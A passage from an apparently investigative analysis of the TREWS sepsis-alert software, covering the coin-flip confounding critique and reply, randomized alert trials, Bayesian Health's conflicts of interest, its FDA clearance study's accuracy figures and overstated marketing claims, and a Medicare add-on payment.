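The imaginary alert could not have saved anybody, because the patients had been treated long before. Yet its study arm got antibiotics earlier and had fewer deaths. After the researchers adjusted for age, sex, other diseases, lactate level and two measures of severity, the odds of death in the control arm were still 2.21 times those in the study arm in San Diego and 1.6 times in Atlanta. The difference disappeared only when they also adjusted for whether a patient had had a lactate test.

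This is good evidence that the design can show a benefit where none exists, even after a reasonable set of adjustments, but weaker evidence about what happened at Johns Hopkins. The researchers allowed only patients with a raised lactate result into the study arm and then chose among them at random, so adjusting for that result was bound to remove the difference. The amount of bias in the TREWS study depends on how closely real clinicians' behavior matched the second step of the protocol.

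Nemati and colleagues also pointed out that sepsis patients whom TREWS never flagged had a lower death rate than those with promptly confirmed alerts. This is weak evidence against TREWS, since patients whom a risk score misses are likely to be less ill. Their complaint that the mortality paper omitted false alarms and missed cases is fairer, although the adoption study did report sensitivity and the share of alerts that clinicians confirmed.

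### The reply, and the suspicion that nobody recorded

Adams, Henry and Saria (2022) replied in September with *Addressing the ‘coin flip model’ and the role of ‘process of care’*. They objected first that no clinician would respond to such an alert as the protocol assumes, because an alert that fires at random is neither early nor accurate, and staff would soon ignore it. In their view, Nemati's group had merely rediscovered that patients whose sepsis is recognized early do better.

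As the critics had asked, they then checked which orders clinicians had placed in the 24 hours before the alert. Clinicians had ordered a lactate test in that window for 73.6% of patients with prompt confirmation and 64.6% of the others. This imbalance at Johns Hopkins was far smaller than the one in the coin-flip protocol. There, every patient in the study arm had a lactate result, but only about one in six patients in the control arm had a result above 1 mmol/L, by a rough calculation from the size of the two arms.

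Adams, Henry and Saria reran their analysis, this time also adjusting for whether and when staff had ordered lactate, blood cultures and fluids, the time of day, and the number of recent admissions and alerts. The adjusted difference in deaths fell from 3.3 percentage points to 2.7 (confidence interval 1.1 to 4.5). Patients whose alerts were confirmed promptly still had slightly less organ failure after three days, and their median stay was still about nine hours shorter.

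The reply settles the narrow question of whether orders that clinicians placed before the alert explain the association. Those orders, which the critics considered the most likely confounder, account for only a small part of it.

But blood cultures were a better sign of suspicion than lactate, the test the critics had picked. Staff had ordered a blood culture before the alert for 70.1% of patients with prompt confirmation and 51.4% of the others, a gap twice as wide as the one for lactate. Doctors order blood cultures to look for bacteria in the blood, so they had probably started to suspect infection in most of the promptly confirmed cases before TREWS raised its alert. The adjustment can account for that earlier suspicion when it compares deaths, but the alert still had less to add for these patients, whatever the comparison shows.

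A more revealing analysis would include only patients without an earlier blood culture order. Of these, 1,262 had prompt confirmation and 1,291 did not, so the groups are large and nearly equal in size. The reply does not give their death rates.

Suspicion that goes unrecorded is a harder problem, and Adams, Henry and Saria concede that it "cannot be directly measured". A doctor in the interview study made a similar point about TREWS, saying that it "can't help you with what it can't see" at the bedside. Statistical adjustment can't account for unrecorded information either, so it relies on the same untestable assumption of no unmeasured confounding as the counterfactual Gaussian process.

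A short calculation shows how strong the hidden suspicion would have to be. Suppose that prompt confirmation has no effect at all and that unrecorded suspicion produces the entire remaining gap. In the simplest case,

gap in deaths = (s₁ − s₀) × (m₀ − m₁)

where s₁ and s₀ are the shares of patients with and without prompt confirmation whose doctors already suspected sepsis, and m₁ and m₀ are the death rates with and without such early suspicion. If the shares differed by 19 points, as they did for blood cultures, the death rates would have to differ by about 15 points to produce a gap of 2.7. That is hard to believe when only about 16% of all the patients died. If the shares differed by 30 points, a difference of 9 points in the death rates would be enough.

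Unrecorded suspicion alone is unlikely to explain the whole association, because its effect would have to come on top of what the recorded tests and vital signs already capture. It could still explain a good part, and unmeasured complexity or overworked staff could explain more. The two rounds of adjustment removed about 40% of the original 4.6 points. It seems reasonable to believe that prompt recognition helped some patients, but the study cannot show how many of them were recognized promptly because of TREWS.

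### Whether a hospital can randomize a sepsis alert

Both sides wanted randomized trials. When Henry and colleagues asked clinicians what would persuade them to act on an alert before symptoms appeared, some cited trial evidence. In Scientific American, Mark Sendak, a physician at Duke who works on a similar system, praised the TREWS papers but hoped for standardized trials with outside partners who have no stake in the results.

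A randomized trial of an alert is harder to run than one of a drug. If the trial randomized individual patients, the same doctors would treat patients with and without alerts, and habits learned from one group would carry over to the other. Randomizing whole wards or hospitals reduces this problem but requires many of them. Staff who already believe an alert works may also object to hiding it.

A stepped-wedge trial deals with that last objection. Every ward eventually gets the alert, but in random order, so during the rollout some wards have it while others are still waiting. Johns Hopkins introduced TREWS at its five hospitals one after another between April 2018 and May 2019, and could in principle have randomized the order. Randomizing by ward would have given a more precise result than randomizing only five hospitals.

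SCREEN, a trial in Saudi Arabia published in JAMA in 2025, tested a simpler alert than TREWS by randomizing 45 wards in five hospitals, according to NEJM Journal Watch. The alert used no machine learning. It appeared when a patient had at least two of three signs within 12 hours: fast breathing, low blood pressure or an altered mental state. On wards that had not yet started using the alert, the software applied the same rule without showing anyone the result. The researchers could therefore compare patients who had a visible alert with similar patients who did not, a comparison missing from the TREWS study.

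The trial covered 60,055 admissions, and its outcome is hard to interpret. Critical Care Reviews reports that 3.2% of patients died with screening and 3.1% without. After adjustment for the ward and the time period, the risk of death was 15% lower with screening, with a confidence interval of 7% to 23%. The adjustment matters because patients with the alert come later on average in a stepped-wedge trial, and this trial ran during the pandemic. At admission, 11.8% of the screened patients had COVID-19, compared with 5.2% of the others. The researchers had planned to report the adjusted result, but it depends on the statistical model having separated the effect of the alert from that of the pandemic.

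SCREEN also recorded possible harms. With screening, more patients needed emergency resuscitation, started dialysis, or caught *Clostridioides difficile*, a gut infection that often follows antibiotics. These increases remained after adjustment, but fewer patients needed drugs to support their blood pressure. An analysis of only patients with confirmed sepsis, like the one for TREWS, would miss any harm to the much larger number of people who get a false alarm.

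SCREEN can't show whether TREWS saves lives, because its alert was cruder than TREWS and the trial left out emergency departments, where most TREWS alerts first appear. It does show that hospitals can randomize a sepsis alert on a large scale, even under very bad conditions. A smaller trial in Thailand also randomized a machine-learning alert, in an emergency department. According to a 2025 systematic review, *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention*, 68% of sepsis patients in the alert group got antibiotics within an hour of arrival, compared with about 60% under usual care.

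Even a plausible alert may not work. AHRQ, the US agency for health care quality research, reviewed the evidence on sepsis prediction systems and found no support for the claim that they reduce deaths or shorten hospital stays in adults.

No randomized trial of TREWS itself appears to have been reported by late 2026. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism*, a paper from August 2026, still relies on the 2022 cohort and warns that confounding remains possible because nobody randomized the clinicians' response. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, from October 2026, describes the same cohort as a "trial" that "showed reduced sepsis mortality".

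## Bayesian Health, FDA clearance and the conflict of interest

The team that linked prompt responses to TREWS with fewer deaths also had a financial interest in the software. Saria is the chief executive of Bayesian Health, which she founded to turn her lab's research into a product, according to Healthcare Dive. The company launched publicly in July 2021, a year before the TREWS papers came out, with $15 million from investors led by Andreessen Horowitz. By May 2026, its users included the Cleveland Clinic, MemorialCare in California and the University of Rochester.

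### The financial interests and the safeguards

Adams and colleagues disclosed in the competing-interests statement of their mortality paper that Saria and Johns Hopkins both hold equity in Bayesian Health. A license agreement between the company and the university entitles Saria, Henry and the university to a share of the revenue. Johns Hopkins reviewed and approved the arrangement under its conflict-of-interest policies.

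Two of the critics, Nemati and Shashikumar, also had a financial interest, as co-founders of Healcisio, a company that develops competing sepsis software. The financial interests on both sides don't make either the coin-flip argument or the reply to it wrong.

The disclosures still raise a concern, because a study without randomization leaves many decisions to the researchers. Adams and colleagues had to choose how quickly a clinician had to respond to count as prompt, and which differences between patients to adjust for. Other reasonable choices could have produced a larger or smaller effect. The researchers also decide what to publish. An independent team with access to the records could have reported the death rates missing from the researchers' reply to Nemati's group. The trials with outside partners that Sendak called for would address the same problem.

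The safeguards against such a conflict are disclosure, university oversight, peer review and outside regulators. Disclosure warns readers but doesn't change who does the analysis. Johns Hopkins' oversight is not fully independent, because the university owns part of the company. Peer reviewers can question the methods, but they rarely rerun an analysis on a hospital's records. The FDA has no stake in the company's sales and can ask for new data, but it assessed whether the software identifies sepsis accurately, not whether using it saves lives.

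### The accuracy study behind the clearance

The FDA received the application in March 2025 and cleared the Sepsis Flagging Device on April 30, 2026 (FDA, *510(k) Premarket Notification*, 2026). Under the 510(k) process, a manufacturer must show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on the market. FDA approval is a separate, stricter process for the highest-risk devices.

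For FDA clearance, Bayesian Health compared its software with Sepsis ImmunoScore, made by Prenosis (FDA, 2026). ImmunoScore gives a single risk score for a patient whose doctor already suspects sepsis and has ordered a blood culture. Bayesian Health's software monitors adult patients continuously from their arrival, whether or not anyone suspects sepsis. In the study summary it prepared, the company argued that this difference raised no new questions about safety or effectiveness, and the FDA accepted the two devices as equivalent.

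The company's entry in CMS's *Tracking Form for Applicants for New Technology Add-on Payments* lists TREWS as the device's previous name, but the current model may not be the one that the five Johns Hopkins hospitals used from 2018. The entry also describes predictions up to four days ahead, whereas the FDA cleared the device for sepsis developing within 24 hours.

The current model uses 115 items from a patient's record, including medications, procedures and requests for specialist consultations. These three are process-of-care variables, so the model can learn from what the staff already suspect, as the Epic model did. Bayesian Health simulated measurement errors and missing data to see how they affected the output. This tests for some kinds of dataset shift, but the summary leaves out the detailed results and the accuracy at each hospital.

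The main study covered 7,732 encounters, meaning emergency visits or admissions, by 7,298 adults at four hospitals. A computer program first ruled out encounters that clearly did not involve sepsis. Physicians who had not seen the program's results then reviewed the remaining records to decide whether the patient had had sepsis and when it began. They also checked a sample of the encounters that had been ruled out. This review, a better standard than billing codes, identified sepsis in 233 encounters, or about 3%.

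| Measure | Result | 95% confidence interval | Requirement set in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Septic encounters flagged within 24 hours of onset (sensitivity) | 185 of 233 (79.4%) | 74.2–84.6% | Lower bound above 80%: missed |
| Non-septic encounters never flagged | 6,715 of 7,499 (89.5%) | 88.8–90.2% | Lower bound above 80%: met |
| Flags that were correct (positive predictive value) | 221 of 1,895 (11.7%) | 10.0–13.2% | None stated |

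The device caught 185 of the 233 septic encounters. By a rough calculation, it needed to catch about 198, or 85%, to meet the sensitivity requirement. The summary acknowledges that the device missed the requirement and bases the claim of equivalence on "the totality of device performance", including the accuracy of individual flags. It adds that sepsis is rarer among all hospital patients than among ImmunoScore's intended patients.

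The share of flagged patients who actually have a disease falls when the disease is rarer, as in the earlier estimate for TREWScore in Utrecht:

share correct = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + false alarm rate × (1 − prevalence))

At 3% prevalence, the study's sensitivity of 79.4% and false alarm rate of 10.5% give

(0.794 × 0.03) / (0.794 × 0.03 + 0.105 × 0.97) ≈ 0.19

With the same two rates, about 76% of flags would be correct in a group where 30% of patients had sepsis. The real figure for patients already suspected of having sepsis would probably be lower, because those without it often have similar symptoms and would set off more false alarms. Even so, the calculation shows why it would be unfair to expect the same share of correct flags from the two devices.

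The rarity of sepsis explains the low share of correct flags but not the missed sensitivity requirement, because sensitivity is measured only among patients who have sepsis. The summary omits ImmunoScore's accuracy figures, so readers can't check how close the two devices were. The shortfall in sensitivity was modest, and the FDA could reasonably decide that the device was still useful as an aid to clinicians. But a requirement set in advance is a weaker safeguard if a manufacturer can miss it and rely on other results.

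The study also shows little about how early the warnings come. A flag counted as correct if it came within 24 hours of the onset of sepsis, even after onset. The summary does not give the number that came before onset, or before a clinician suspected sepsis. It reports no statistically significant differences in accuracy by race, gender, age or ethnicity, but with only 233 septic encounters, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference.

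None of the results concern treatment or survival. The FDA cleared the device on evidence that it can identify patients with sepsis, and the evidence that patients benefit still comes from the disputed 2022 research.

### The company's claims

In its announcement of May 12, 2026, which appeared in Health IT Outcomes' *Bayesian Health Receives First-Ever FDA Clearance For Continuous AI Sepsis Monitoring*, the company based its main clinical claims on the 2022 research, including the claim that "1 in 3 cases were physician confirmed". That figure measures something different from the 11.7%, though it sounds far better.

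The company's figure appears to come from the adoption study. Clinicians in that study evaluated 89% of the TREWS alerts and confirmed 38% of those, or 34% of all alerts. Confirming an alert meant that the clinician suspected sepsis at the time, after seeing the alert, whereas physicians in the FDA study decided afterwards whether the patient had had sepsis.

The FDA study also counted every flag separately, so five flags for a patient without sepsis counted as five false flags. A flag for a septic patient also counted as false if it came outside the 24-hour window. Counting each encounter once gives a higher share of correct results, with 185 septic encounters flagged correctly and 784 others flagged wrongly.

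| Source | Share correct | What counts as correct |
|---|---|---|
| Company announcement | About 1 in 3 alerts | A clinician who saw the alert confirmed it |
| Adoption study, 2022 | 25% of alerts | The patient met the researchers' criteria for sepsis |
| FDA study, by encounter (calculated from its results) | 19% of flagged encounters | Physicians later found sepsis, with onset within 24 hours of a flag |
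| FDA study, by flag | 11.7% of flags | Physicians later found sepsis, with onset within 24 hours of that flag |

The middle two rows are the fairest comparison because the adoption study seems to have counted each visit once. In those rows, the cleared device did slightly worse than TREWS, although sepsis was more common in the FDA study (3% of encounters against 2%). The hospitals and the definitions of sepsis differed, so this is not good evidence that the software has become less accurate. For a nurse who wants to know how often a new flag will be right, the relevant figure is 11.7%.

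The company's most important claim is that sepsis patients are 18% less likely to die "when clinicians act on Bayesian's alerts in time". Most people will take this to mean that acting on an alert lowers the risk of death, though it could also describe just the association that Adams and colleagues reported. The announcement attributes the finding to a study of 764,707 encounters, 17,538 of them with sepsis, but the comparison of deaths included 6,877 patients.

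The claim became stronger as others repeated it. CIDRAP's *FDA clears first AI-based early warning system for sepsis*, a University of Minnesota news brief, presented the company's wording as the finding of the 2022 study. The trade magazine 24x7, citing a Johns Hopkins release, reported that the system itself "significantly reduced" deaths. An AI-generated summary in OECD's *FDA Approves AI System for Early Sepsis Detection, Reducing Mortality* (2026) describes the system as "reducing sepsis mortality by nearly 20% in U.S. hospitals". Supporting that claim would require comparing patients with and without the software, which the 2022 study did not do. Healthcare Dive was more careful and explained the original comparison before giving the company's version.

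Saria also made the causal claim directly in the May announcement, saying that "proactive, continuous monitoring saves lives" and should be standard in every hospital. This may be true, but the 2022 study cannot establish it. The announcement was about FDA clearance, so readers could easily assume that the agency had checked the claim. The Johns Hopkins release added to the confusion by quoting her calling the decision "FDA approval".

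### A Medicare payment without proof of benefit

On September 2, 2026, Bayesian Health (2026) announced that Medicare, the US public insurance program mainly for people over 65, had approved an add-on payment for the device. Medicare usually pays hospitals a fixed amount per stay, based on the diagnosis, and an add-on payment covers part of the extra cost of a new technology. The maximum for the device is $61.84 per case for the fiscal year that began in October 2026, according to the *FY 2027 IPPS LTCH PPS Final Rule Summary* (2026) from HFMA, an association of hospital finance managers.

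The sum is small because the software is cheap per patient. In its *Fiscal Year 2027 Hospital Inpatient Prospective Payment System Final Rule* (2026), the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services set the maximum for another AI product at 65% of its average cost. If the same rate applies to the Sepsis Flagging Device, it would cost about $95 per case.

A technology normally qualifies only if it is new and costly enough and offers a substantial clinical improvement over existing care. Bayesian Health applied through an alternative pathway that waived the clinical improvement requirement for devices in the FDA's Breakthrough Devices Program, which the company's software had joined in 2023. The company needed FDA authorization by May 1, 2026, and received it on April 30.

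Some people who commented on the proposed payment raised concerns about the device's performance, while others argued that hospitals should treat the software as an ordinary operating cost. CMS replied that the device was exempt from having to prove a clinical improvement. The payment therefore supports the financial case for the software, but it is not evidence that patients do better with it. In the May announcement in BioSpace's *Bayesian Health Receives First-Ever FDA Clearance for Continuous AI Sepsis Monitoring*, the company nevertheless suggested that the payment would support "both the clinical and financial case" for its product.

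According to HFMA, CMS approved 16 of the 17 technologies it assessed under the alternative pathway in its final rule, but only three of the seven under the traditional one. In two of the four refusals, CMS could not determine whether the technology offered a substantial improvement. The applicants were different kinds of products, so the gap only roughly indicates how much the improvement requirement matters.

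The same rule that approved the payment also repealed the alternative pathway. Starting with applications for fiscal year 2028, manufacturers will generally have to show substantial clinical improvement. Devices that had Breakthrough status by the end of September 2026 and receive FDA authorization by May 2028 can still use the old pathway through fiscal year 2029. CMS argued that the pathway may have reduced companies' incentive to collect data on patient outcomes. Opponents replied that the pathway helped important devices reach patients sooner, and that CMS had not shown it led to harm or wasteful spending. The repeal does not affect technologies that CMS had already approved, so Bayesian Health can keep its payment without producing data on patient outcomes.

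### Monitoring after sale and Saria's standard for clinical AI

The FDA summary includes a plan for monitoring the device after sale. The company is to collect data on accuracy, by encounter and by flag, and report the results to users. If accuracy falls, it is to investigate what has changed since the validation study, assess the effect on safety and take corrective action if necessary. This resembles what Finlayson and colleagues recommended for most kinds of dataset shift.

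The summary of the plan does not specify how large a drop would trigger action. Sensitivity will be especially hard to track, because finding missed cases requires someone to review the records of patients the software never flagged, as physicians did for the validation study. The plan as summarized does not include measuring whether the device affects survival.

Correcting a problem could also take time. Some manufacturers get the FDA to authorize a plan for specified changes to their algorithms in advance, but the agency's database lists no such plan for this device. Major retraining to suit changes at a hospital might therefore need a new FDA submission.

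In the May announcement, Saria said the clearance resulted from years of validating that the software fits into clinicians' work and helps them act before a patient deteriorates. "That's the bar clinical AI should be held to," she said. Neri Cohen, who heads the company's clinical work, said developers should also measure outcomes for long enough to know that a system still works.

The adoption study provides good evidence for the first part of Saria's standard, since clinicians at the five hospitals evaluated most of the alerts. The evidence that the software helps them catch sepsis early is weaker, because the FDA summary does not separate early flags from late ones and confounding may explain part of the 2022 result. Saria's statement did not mention randomized trials, although she and her coauthors had called for them in 2022.
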